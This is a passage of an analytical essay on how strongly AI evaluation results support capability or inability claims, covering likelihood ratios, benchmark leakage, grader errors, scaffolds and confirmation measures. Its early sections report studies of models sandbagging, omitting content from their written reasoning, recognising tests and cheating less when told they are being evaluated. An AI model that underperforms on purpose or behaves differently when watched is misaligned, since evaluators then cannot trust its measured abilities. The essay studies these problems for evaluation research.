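This experiment does not provide a detection rate to use in the calculation. Taylor and colleagues decline to give one because they had only ten models, including five from an earlier trial game, and a single blue team. The outcome also depended on how hard the red team tried. In the trial game, where the red team made only a token effort, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and was moderately suspicious of the other, without accusing any honest models. The scoring rules may also have distorted the results, because they rewarded the blue team for being at least 90% sure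 of its accusations.

The experiment gives better guidance on what testers should do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on the tested task to remove any sandbagging, without first trying to detect it. This training also helps models that did badly for reasons other than sandbagging. In the table above, it might move the cases in the rows for sandbagging and for weak prompts and tools into the top row, which would lower the total to 0.24 and raise the ratio to about 4. Training might also teach the model something new, but this is less serious for an inability claim than for a capability claim, because a model that fails even after extra help is more likely to lack the ability.

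This remedy has limits. Testers need a correct demonstration, which is expensive for a project lasting several days and may not exist for open-ended research. Training on other kinds of task did not raise Oak's hacking score. The experiment also used models with a trained habit of underperforming, and a model that sandbagged strategically might resist the corrective training.

On the other hand, such a model might have to plan its sandbagging in writing, where testers could read it. But AISI more recently found that, without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. A transcript with nothing suspicious in it is therefore weaker evidence of an honest effort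 than it would have been a year or two ago.

CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report that AISI released in December 2025, states that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to. AISI had no evidence at that time of models doing so spontaneously. This is a reason for giving sandbagging a low weight, but only a weak one if testers miss most cases.

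Reviewers can also set the weight too low by forgetting that it is a probability given not-C. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability and a 1% chance that it has the ability and is hiding it. The weight for sandbagging is 0.01 / 0.10, or 0.10. Raising the sandbagging row of the table to 0.10 and lowering the top row by the same amount would increase the total to 0.38 and reduce the ratio to 2.5.

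The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case objected that it contained no proof that the model had not sandbagged. Judging by the auditing game, a developer would find this very hard to prove from test transcripts, and could more realistically report that the model still failed after training on correct demonstrations.

### Models that suspect a test

A model must have some idea that it is being tested before it can sandbag, and current models very often do. AISI found that, in 96% of runs of one test, the pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts within a few months.

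A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't by itself show that it underperformed, because the model may respond by trying harder, holding back or carrying on as before. If nearly every run contains a remark about being tested, the remark also does little to identify the runs in which the model held back. Suppose an honest model considers the possibility of a test in 96% of its runs and a sandbagging model does so in all of them. Such a remark then gives a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.96, or about 1.04, in favour of sandbagging.

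In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) separated models' suspicion that they were being tested from the effects of that suspicion. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the models had been trying to look good for the testers.

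Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was for did. The correct objective shifted their results substantially in one direction, and a wrong one shifted them in the other. The models that most often stated a wrong objective had the largest gaps between evaluation and real use. These tests measured conduct, so they don't show what would happen to a capability score. They do suggest that testers should look at what a model thinks the test is for and whether it believes a high score would have consequences.

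There is some evidence that a newer model reacts more strongly to being told it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, then fell from 34% of runs to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. The change was also in how the model went about the task, which is not the same as hiding what it could do.

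Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audit scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A score of 6 means that signs of this awareness inside the model are connected to a particular choice it made. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether such choices made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. To support a claim that the model lacks an ability, testers would need to compare its scores on the same tasks with and without signs that it is being tested.

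## How likely is a passed test if the model lacks the ability?

In the software example, a pass is much stronger evidence than a failure. A model that can complete multi-day projects passes the test with probability 0.70, and a model that can't passes with probability 0.05. A pass therefore supports the capability claim with a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.05, or 14. The failed project supported the inability claim with a ratio of only 3.2.

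The difference comes from the two error rates. A capable model fails 30% of the time, for reasons such as a weak prompt or sandbagging, but an incapable model is unlikely to finish a large software project by accident. On any test that capable models pass more often than incapable ones, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure if incapable models pass less often than capable models fail.

However, the figure of 0.05 assumes that the model has never seen the answers. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the project and its solution were in the training data, and that a model without the ability would pass a leaked test 90% of the time. Then

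P(E | not-C) = 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.035 + 0.27 ≈ 0.31

and the ratio falls to about 2.3. A reviewer who started at 0.5 ends up 70% sure that the model has the ability, instead of 93%. Incapable models now pass about as often as capable models fail, so a pass has lost its advantage. (A leak would help capable models a little too. If they also passed leaked tests 90% of the time, their overall pass rate would be 0.76 and the ratio 2.5.)

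Even a small chance of a leak matters, because a model without the ability would otherwise be so unlikely to pass. A 5% chance of a leak nearly halves the likelihood ratio, from 14 to 7.6.

### Test items in the training data

Developers train models on large amounts of web text, which includes many public tests and their answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a search for leaked questions in four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it answered. If it then wrote out another question from the same benchmark, with the full wording and the official answer, they counted that question as leaked.

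Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, in one case including the original's spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. The others lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This adjustment may be too harsh, since ERNIE could perhaps have solved some of the leaked problems anyway, but it may also be too lenient, since it misses anything that a model learned but didn't reproduce.

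Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the effect of leaked test information by leaking it deliberately. Singh wrote 2,048 new database and Python tasks with four options each, where the right option depended on an arbitrary fact that couldn't be worked out from the task. Singh trained one copy of a model on the facts for half the tasks and another copy on the facts for the other half, then compared the two copies on every task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the level of guessing. When Singh paraphrased the tasks, the gain was nearly the same, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. The two models were fairly small, so the effect on larger ones may differ, but the result is a reason not to assume that rewording a test removes the effect of a leak.

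A better check is to change a task so that the remembered answer is wrong. MaxxBench does this by altering the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded on 83.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 68.0% at the altered ones, although the altered tasks may also be somewhat harder. Testers can also search transcripts for knowledge the model shouldn't have. On 9 of 63 tasks in another benchmark, the same model stated rules from the hidden grading tests that weren't in its instructions or anything it had read during the task. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one task.

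### Shortcuts

A model may also find the right answer without using the skill the question is meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, looking for shortcuts that replaced an essential step with a guess, a numerical search or a half-remembered formula. Experts labelled 300 solutions, and the researchers used these labels to tune a panel of three AI judges, which then examined the rest. The panel classed 44.1% of GPT-4.1's correct answers as shortcuts, the highest share of any model, and 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, the lowest.

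Ren and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found. But the panel also wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered clean. With those error rates, it would overcount shortcuts whenever they made up fewer than about 30% of solutions, so the figures are better read as rough estimates.

They are also shares of the correct answers, whereas the likelihood is the chance of a correct answer without a valid solution. GPT-4.1 solved 5.7% of the problems validly and another 4.4% by shortcut, so it got the right answer on about 5% of the problems it didn't solve validly. For Claude Opus 4.7, which solved 33.1% validly and 8.9% by shortcut, the figure is 13%. Shortcuts account for a larger share of GPT-4.1's correct answers mainly because it had so few valid ones. The 5% and 13% figures roughly estimate P(E | not-C),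 since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the problem validly.

Testers can check for shortcuts by reading the model's working or by telling it not to take them. In a separate experiment, Ren and colleagues told three stronger models not to take shortcuts and let them decline to answer. With the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of problems solved validly fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%.

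### Errors by automatic graders

Automatic graders sometimes accept work that is wrong. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR tested this on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the automatic grader, without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed a sample of human patches that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers' acceptance rate for AI patches was 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. About half of the passing patches would not have been good enough to adopt.

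Some of those patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. If the claim is that a model can fix bugs, only the first group are false positives. The software claim set out earlier requires work that an experienced reviewer would accept without changes, so both groups are false positives for that claim.

Other graders make far fewer mistakes. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), the official judge of the programming site LeetCode rejected only four of the 216 passing patches it checked. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of a benchmark called SWE-Bench Pro. An AI-assisted review found that 4.1% of tasks had tests weak enough to let incomplete fixes pass, while human engineers put the share at 9.4%.

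A simple check is to grade an agent that certainly lacks the ability. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) used one that merely repeated each instruction, and found real defects in a benchmark. Such an agent's pass rate directly measures P(E | not-C) for the weakest possible model. Testers can also look for mistakes among the passes and turn them into new tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) had AI agents review patches that had passed and write scripts to expose the faulty ones. It turned the scripts that worked into tests, which caught 264 of 484 wrongly accepted patches.

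### The best of many attempts

A model with a 5% chance of passing by luck has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. A capable model in the software example would almost certainly pass at least once, so if the tester reports only the best of the five attempts, the likelihood ratio for a pass falls from 14 to 4.4.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much repeated attempts help. They ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% on all five. They calculated the middle figure from the ten runs. If an agent solves a task in c of m runs, the chance that k runs picked at random include a success is

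1 − choose(m − c, k) / choose(m, k)

where choose(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of m. For a task solved in two of ten runs, the chance for five picks is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

Extra attempts are not a rival explanation if the claim allows them, as the software claim does. The reviewer then calculates both likelihoods for five attempts. But a user also needs a way to tell which attempt worked, and a real project may not have a grader. Testers should report the number of attempts and the result of each.

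Picking the best model has a similar effect, because the top scorer on a leaderboard is usually a good model that was also lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this luck by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the models again. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified it was too high by 0.9 points, more than the 0.8 points by which a new leader typically overtook the old one in 2025. To check for this bias, evaluators can choose the winner on half of the tasks and score it on the other half. The bias is too small to affect most claims about what a model can do, but it can undermine a claim that one model is better than another.

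### Help from the scaffold or a person

A good scaffold can help a weak model pass a test. *DeltaScience* (2026) reports that moving the model HY4 to a different scaffold raised its score on scientific problems by 11.0 points out of 100, while changing the model but not the scaffold made a difference of only 5.1 to 6.0 points. The scaffold's effect varies greatly between models. On the financial exams in *JFinBench* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored between 43.9 and 74.7 depending on the scaffold, while GPT-6 Astra stayed within half a point of 97. Averaged over many benchmarks, the model still matters more than the scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that the spread between models is 5.2 times the spread between scaffolds.

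Sometimes a scaffold only makes a model faster. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) found that a longer time limit closed a 20-point gap between scaffolds for GPT 5.4. If a model passes only with a particular scaffold, the pass is good evidence that the two together have the ability, but weaker evidence that the model has it with ordinary tools. Running the same model in a minimal scaffold shows how much of the score depends on the added scaffolding.

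There is less evidence on the effect of help from people. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) comes closest, with a pilot on 700 software tasks in which splitting the work into several requests roughly doubled the cost but produced no stable change in the success rate. Those requests only divided up the task, however, whereas a person who says "the bug is in the other file" has done part of it. Testers should therefore record every human message and repeat the test without the messages that contain hints.

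### Could a system without the ability pass?

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, proposes looking for false positives before running a benchmark. The method has four steps: stating the capability claim, identifying the theory behind it, working out what a system would need under that theory, and asking whether the benchmark can tell such a system from one that succeeds in a simpler way. A benchmark fails the last step, called the discriminative validity test, if a system without the claimed mechanism can pass or if the benchmark cannot pick out a system that has it.

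Kalaitzidis applies the method to a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI that learns by itself from experience. They suggest comparing how many trials a system and a person need to learn a new task. In one of the theories they draw on, learning means correcting errors through continuous feedback from the environment. But a system could match the human number of trials without learning anything new if its earlier training happened to cover the task. Kalaitzidis therefore proposes interrupting the feedback during the test. This should impair a system that relies on feedback but have little effect on one that relies on earlier training.

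Almost every benchmark would fail the strict test, because a table of stored answers can pass any fixed set of questions. The likelihood ratio also takes into account how probable such a system is. A stored table is unlikely for a private test written last week but a serious possibility for HumanEval. The strict test still helps reviewers find rival explanations, which they can then weigh. Kalaitzidis worked through the example on paper and did not run an experiment.

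### Changing the data to see whether the answer follows

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did run one, on AI agents that analyse biological data. Benchmarks for these agents give the agent a question and a dataset, then check its final answer. A correct answer is supposed to show that the agent worked it out from the data, but the answer might have come from its training instead.

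For each question, Zhang and Li prepared three altered versions of the data. The first shuffled the cells and genes and renamed identifiers, which left the evidence intact. The second removed the evidence, for example by deleting the relevant gene. The third reversed it, for example by moving a gene's activity to another cell type, so that a different option became correct. They confirmed each change with a statistic chosen in advance, then gave every version to the same agents. An answer counted as evidence-grounded if it was correct on the original data, changed or came with a warning when the evidence was removed, and switched to the new correct option when the evidence was reversed.

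On 18 questions about single-cell data, the Claude agents were 95% accurate, but they answered 83% correctly without any data. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the dataset and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The benchmark scored this answer as fully correct. Harmless changes altered answers no more often than rerunning the agent did, so random variation doesn't explain the result.

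So an agent that couldn't analyse data would have had about an 83% chance of answering a question correctly. Even if a capable agent always succeeded, the likelihood ratio for one correct answer would be only 1 / 0.83, or 1.2.

A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-known biology. Zhang and Li reply that most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, and that agents followed biologically ordinary reversals only slightly more often than other reversals. They also replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes. Accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with the data barely changed. Agents followed the reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58%.

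So the agents could analyse the data, at least on these ten questions. The original test was weak evidence for a claim that was largely true, and the 41% doesn't estimate how often the agents could do the analysis. Hiding the names improved the test because it raised the maximum ratio for one correct answer on those questions from 1.1 to 3.7.

### Does it matter how the model did it?

One problem in Ren and colleagues' study was to find the six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues count this among the shortcuts they found because it replaced the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the answer is certainly right, and the method would work on other problems of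 the same kind.

Whether this pass is a false positive depends on what it means to lack the ability. Kalaitzidis's test requires a particular mechanism, so success by any other mechanism doesn't count. This requirement resembles what Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, calls the causal account, associated with the psychologist Denny Borsboom. Under that account, a test measures an ability only if the ability exists inside the test-taker and differences in it cause differences in scores.

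Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, and research on models' internals has mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition. Freiesleben prefers an account from the 1950s by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, which defines an ability by its relations to other abilities and tasks. A good reasoner should do well at number sequences, logic puzzles and planning, and these results should correlate as the theory predicts. On this account, a high score on one benchmark isn't enough to show that a model can reason, but the model doesn't have to use any particular inner process.

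A simpler version of this idea defines a capability as reliable performance over a stated range of tasks. The method a model uses then matters only if it fails on some of those tasks.

P(E | not-C) depends on how the capability is defined. Suppose that, out of 1,000 models, 500 complete software projects by planning them, 100 complete them by trial and error, and 400 can't complete them. Models in the first two groups pass the test 70% of the time, and those in the third pass 5% of the time.

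| What counts as having the ability | Models that have it | P(E given C) | P(E given not-C) | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable performance, if trial and error works on all such projects | 600 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.95 |
| Planning the project | 500 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 3.9 | 0.80 |
| Reliable performance, if trial and error works only on projects like those in the test | 500 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 3.9 | 0.80 |

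If the claim requires planning, the 100 models that use trial and error count as not-C, which raises the not-C pass rate to (100 × 0.70 + 400 × 0.05) / 500, or 0.18. The performance definition gives the same figure if trial and error fails on unfamiliar projects. The two sides therefore disagree about the evidence only when trial and error works as well as planning on those projects.

Kalaitzidis accepts that the process view should be rejected if criteria based on mechanisms predict performance in new conditions no better than ordinary benchmarks do. Opponents of the view could accept that test too. Until someone runs the comparison, the performance definition is the better default for claims about what a model can do. This is especially true of dangerous capabilities, because an attack that succeeds by trial and error does the same damage as one the model planned.

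Some claims name a process, and testers can often check them by seeing how the model performs when conditions change. Zhang and Li let agents analyze the data by any method and checked only whether the answer followed the data. An answer from memory is a real success if the claim is that an agent can name the marker gene for a well-known cell type, but it is a false positive under both definitions if the claim is that the agent can identify marker genes from new data, because an agent relying on memory will be wrong whenever the data show something new.

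## Choosing a measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim

The failed software project has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2, but this is only one way to express how strongly it supports the inability claim. Philosophers have proposed many other formulas, and the choice can change which of two claims looks better supported. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several of these confirmation measures in their account of Assurance 2.0. The four main ones carry the names of the people who proposed them:

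Keynes: log (P(C | E) / P(C))

Eells: P(C | E) − P(C)

Good: log (P(E | C) / P(E | not-C))

Kemeny–Oppenheim: (P(E | C) − P(E | not-C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not-C))

With the logarithms included, all four measures are positive if the evidence supports the claim, negative if it counts against the claim, and zero if it has no bearing on it.

To use Keynes's or Eells's measure, an assessor judges how probable the claim was before the test and how probable it is now, then takes the ratio (Keynes) or the difference (Eells). To use the other two, the assessor judges how probable the result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Rushby (2022), in *Confidence Measures for Assurance Cases in CLARISSA*, describes Keynes's measure as how much the evidence increases confidence in the claim, and Good's as how well the evidence distinguishes the claim from the counterclaim. An advantage of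 Good's measure is that, to calculate it, assessors must consider how the result might have come about if the claim were false.

The two reviewers in the software example agreed on the likelihoods but had different priors. With logarithms to base 10, the failed project gives them these scores:

| Measure | Reviewer with a prior of 0.5 | Reviewer with a prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes | 0.18 | 0.34 |
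| Eells | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Good | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The same failure supports the claim nearly twice as strongly for the more sceptical reviewer as for the other reviewer on Keynes's measure, but slightly less strongly on Eells's.

Bloomfield and Rushby see some value in asking for more than one kind of judgement, because the answers can expose inconsistencies. By Bayes' theorem, P(C | E) / P(C) equals P(E | C) / P(E), so a reviewer can calculate Keynes's measure from either ratio. The reviewer with a prior of 0.5 gets 0.76 / 0.50 = 1.52 from the first ratio and 0.95 / 0.625 = 1.52 from the second. If this reviewer had put the overall chance of a failure at 0.80, the second ratio would have been 1.19, and at least one of the four judgements would have had to change.

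They also discuss a measure proposed by Carnap, P(C and E) − P(C) × P(E), but prefer not to use it because irrelevant information can change the score. For the reviewer with a prior of 0.5, the failed project scores 0.16. If the test report also includes a coin toss that came up heads, the combined evidence is half as probable and the score drops to 0.08.

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji's measure, 1 − log P(C | E) / log P(C), is useful for arguments that combine several claims. If two independent claims both score above some threshold, and remain independent given the evidence, the claim that both are true also scores above it. Eells's measure doesn't have this property. If evidence raises the probability of each claim from 0.10 to 0.30, each scores 0.20 on Eells's measure, but the probability that both are true rises only from 0.01 to 0.09, so the joint claim scores 0.08. On Shogenji's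 measure, all three score 0.48. Bloomfield and Rushby are still content with ordinary confirmation measures, because assurance usually calls for strong evidence and they expect the measures to agree on whether evidence is strong.

### When the measures disagree

Two invented cases show that measures of support can disagree. In case A, the evidence raises the probability of a claim from 0.10 to 0.30. In case B, it raises the probability of a different claim from 0.80 to 0.98.

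| Measure | Case A | Case B | Stronger support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eells | 0.20 | 0.18 | A |
| Keynes | 0.48 | 0.09 | A |
| Good | 0.59 | 1.09 | B |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim | 0.59 | 0.85 | B |
| Shogenji | 0.48 | 0.91 | B |

The odds of the claim rise by a factor of 3.9 in case A (from 1/9 to 3/7) and 12.3 in case B (from 4 to 49). These factors are the likelihood ratios, so case B scores higher on Good's measure. But a probability that starts at 0.80 can't rise by more than 0.20, so even conclusive proof of the claim in case B would only tie with case A on Eells's measure and would score lower on Keynes's.

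Case B looks more impressive when we consider the chance that the claim is false, which falls from 0.20 to 0.02. On Keynes's measure, the evidence is therefore weak support for the claim (a factor of 1.2) but strong evidence against its negation (a factor of 10). On Good's measure, the support for a claim always equals the evidence against its negation. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, consider this symmetry a plausible requirement for any measure.

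Crupi and colleagues also constructed an example in which eight measures rank four claims in eight different orders. Evidence raises the claims' probabilities from 0.02 to 0.32, 0.15 to 0.48, 0.50 to 0.75, and 0.70 to 0.98. The claim that reaches 0.98 comes last on Keynes's measure, third on Eells's and second on Good's.

Bloomfield and Rushby's expectation holds in a common case, when a single reviewer compares two pieces of evidence for the same claim. The prior is then the same for both, so all five measures in the table rank the evidence that leads to the higher posterior as stronger. The measures can disagree when the priors differ, whether because of different claims or different reviewers.

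Even strong evidence scores low on Eells's measure when the claim was already probable. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises a claim's probability from 0.90 to 0.999 but scores only 0.10, half as much as the far weaker evidence in case A. The prototype software for Assurance 2.0 lets assessors accept a piece of evidence once its score passes a threshold. With Eells's or Keynes's measure, evidence for an already probable claim might never reach that threshold, however strong it is.

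### The case for the likelihood ratio

Roche's *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination* examines José Zalabardo's 2009 argument for the likelihood ratio. Most people with asthma wheeze and most have a dry cough, but among people without asthma, a dry cough is much more common than wheezing. Wheezing is therefore better evidence of asthma, and Keynes's measure also ranks it higher.

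Zalabardo then supposes that weight loss is as common among people with lung cancer as wheezing is among people with asthma, but that weight loss has a higher rate of false positives. Zalabardo thinks wheezing must therefore be stronger evidence of asthma than weight loss is of lung cancer. The likelihood ratio always gives this result, but Keynes's measure may not, because it also depends on how common each disease is.

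Roche replies with two extreme cases. In one, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 200,000 supports a claim that already had a probability of 0.99. In the other, evidence with a ratio of 100,000 supports a claim that had a probability of only 0.05. Both claims end up practically certain. The first piece of evidence has the higher ratio, but it is hard to believe that it supported its claim more strongly, since that claim's probability could rise by at most 0.01.

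Roche concludes that confirmation has two useful senses. Eells's and Keynes's measures show how much the probability of a claim increased, while the likelihood ratio shows how well the evidence discriminates between the claim and its negation. Someone designing a test for a disease should prefer a false-positive rate of 1 in 20 to one of 1 in 10, other things being equal, however common the disease is. AI evaluations are also tests that people design and reuse, so reviewers usually need to assess how well their results discriminate.

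The philosopher Olav Vassend argues for Good's measure on the grounds that support should be measured on an interval scale, where equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, as with degrees of temperature. People don't know their own probabilities exactly. If a small error in the prior changed the scores of some claims much more than others, the difference between two scores would have no fixed meaning. *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity* (2014) therefore requires that a small error in the prior have the same effect on the score whatever the prior x and the posterior y.

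What counts as small depends on the probability, since an error of 0.05 is minor at 0.5 but enormous at 0.00001. Vassend scales errors by x(1 − x), which shrinks towards both 0 and 1 and is the same for a claim as for its negation. If f(x, y) is the measure and ε is the size of the error, the requirement for the prior is

f(x + x(1 − x)ε, y) − f(x, y) = g(ε)

where g doesn't depend on x or y. Dividing both sides by x(1 − x)ε and letting ε go to zero gives

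∂f/∂x = g′(0) / (x(1 − x))

Integrating the right-hand side gives a multiple of log (x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the prior odds. By the same reasoning, the posterior contributes a multiple of the logarithm of the posterior odds. The score must be zero when x = y, so the two terms must cancel there. The score is therefore a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio of posterior odds to prior odds, which is Good's measure apart from the choice of unit.

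Vassend concludes only that if any measure has an interval scale, it is Good's. This conclusion also depends on how errors scale with probability. If they are the same size at every probability, the argument leads to Eells's measure, and if they are proportional to the probability, it leads to Keynes's. Similarly, Huber (2008), in *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure*, slightly changed an argument that Keynes's measure is the "one true measure of confirmation" and arrived at Good's instead. These proofs are only as convincing as their assumptions. Vassend's way of scaling errors is the most plausible of the three because anyone who is unsure about a claim is equally unsure about its negation.

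Interval scales also give a reason to prefer Good's measure to Kemeny and Oppenheim's. If r is the likelihood ratio, Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure equals (r − 1) / (r + 1), so both measures always rank evidence in the same order. However, likelihood ratios of 100 and 1,000 score 2 and 3 on Good's measure but 0.980 and 0.998 on Kemeny and Oppenheim's, where the tenfold difference looks trivial. Vassend (2017) argues in *Confirmation and the ordinal equivalence thesis* that if only the order mattered, nobody could say whether evidence substantially favours one hypothesis over another.

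Some experimental results suggest that people weigh evidence by likelihoods without being told to. Crupi and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 26 people watched ten draws from an urn that held either 30 black and 10 white balls or 15 black and 25 white ones. The participants judged how strongly each draw supported each possibility. Their judgements had an average correlation of about 0.75 with Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, 0.58 with Eells's, and 0.50 with the posterior. Crupi and colleagues' own measure, which divides the rise in probability by the largest possible rise, did slightly better, at 0.77. But the participants knew the two possible contents of the urn, whereas reviewers of AI evaluations have to estimate the likelihoods themselves.

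### Priors over the rivals

The likelihood ratio suits disputes between people with different priors, but only if they agree on P(E | not-C). That probability depends on how much weight they give to each way the claim could be false.

Suppose C is the claim that a model lacks an ability, and E is a failed software project. A model without the ability fails 95% of projects. A capable model is either strong, and fails 10%, or mediocre, and fails 80%. Two reviewers accept these figures, but one thinks that 90% of capable models are strong and the other thinks that 90% are mediocre. For the first reviewer, P(E | not-C) is 0.17 and the likelihood ratio for a failed project is 5.6. For the second, P(E | not-C) is 0.73 and the ratio is 1.3. They disagree about the strength of the evidence because they have different priors over the two types of capable model. A reviewer could even make an inability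 claim look better supported just by assuming that any capable model would be very capable.

The reviewers could instead report a separate ratio for each rival, 9.5 against a strong model and 1.2 against a mediocre one. The statistician Richard Royall accepts only comparisons of this kind, between precise hypotheses. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018), part of a book by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, describes his example of a new treatment that helps 9 of 17 patients, where the old one helped about 20%. Royall declines to call this strong evidence that the new treatment's success rate is above 20%, though that seems obvious, because the claim includes a rate of 90%, under which the result would be 22 times less probable than under a rate of 20%. Comparing only precise hypotheses keeps priors out of the calculation, but a safety case needs a judgement on broad claims like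 this one.

### Severity

In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) avoids priors over the rivals by assessing how good a test was at finding errors. For Mayo, data support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. Mayo calls this probability the severity with which the claim passed.

If a test is pass/fail, the severity of the inability claim after a failure is 1 − P(E | not-C), or 0.70 in the software example. A low P(E | not-C) therefore gives high severity and, for an inability claim, a high likelihood ratio. If every capable model would fail the test, the severity is zero and the likelihood ratio is at most 1.

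The two approaches differ when not-C covers many levels of ability. Mayo considers the level that is hardest to rule out instead of averaging over them all. Suppose a model fails all of 20 independent projects. A model that completes one in five such projects would fail all 20 with probability 0.01, and a better model would be even less likely to. The claim that the model completes fewer than one in five therefore passes with a severity of 0.99. The severity is 0.88 for the claim that it completes fewer than one in ten, but only 0.18 for fewer than one in a hundred. The calculation doesn't require prior probabilities for the success rates.

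Without such a threshold, severity can be as hard to work out as the second likelihood. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* considers a woman whose judgements are right in 60 of 100 trials, a result that has a probability of 0.03 if she is guessing. The claim that she has some skill passes with a severity of 0.97. The severity of the claim that she is guessing would depend on how skilled she is if she isn't guessing, and the negation of the claim doesn't specify that. The claim that a model can't do a task at all has the same problem, because its negation doesn't specify how well the model can do the task.

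Severity is also much stricter about sandbagging, because it is judged against the hardest rival. A model that hides its ability would fail all 20 projects, so the inability claim has zero severity against this rival. In a likelihood ratio, the same possibility counts only in proportion to its weight, which might be 1%. Testers who wanted a severe test would have to check for sandbagging separately.

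Severity can also be high when the evidence is weak. Suppose a test is so hard that only 10% of capable models and 5% of incapable ones pass it. If a model passes, the claim that it is capable has a severity of 0.95, but the likelihood ratio is only 2. The ratio is the better guide here, since a capable model is only twice as likely to pass as an incapable one.

Likelihood ratios and severity differ most sharply on claims that people choose after seeing the results. For example, someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck, turns over the top card and finds the ace of diamonds. The hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds then has a likelihood ratio of 52 against a normal deck. Any other card would have given the same support to a matching hypothesis, so the severity is zero. Royall accepts that the card is strong evidence for the trick deck, and says people still disbelieve that hypothesis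 because its prior probability is low.

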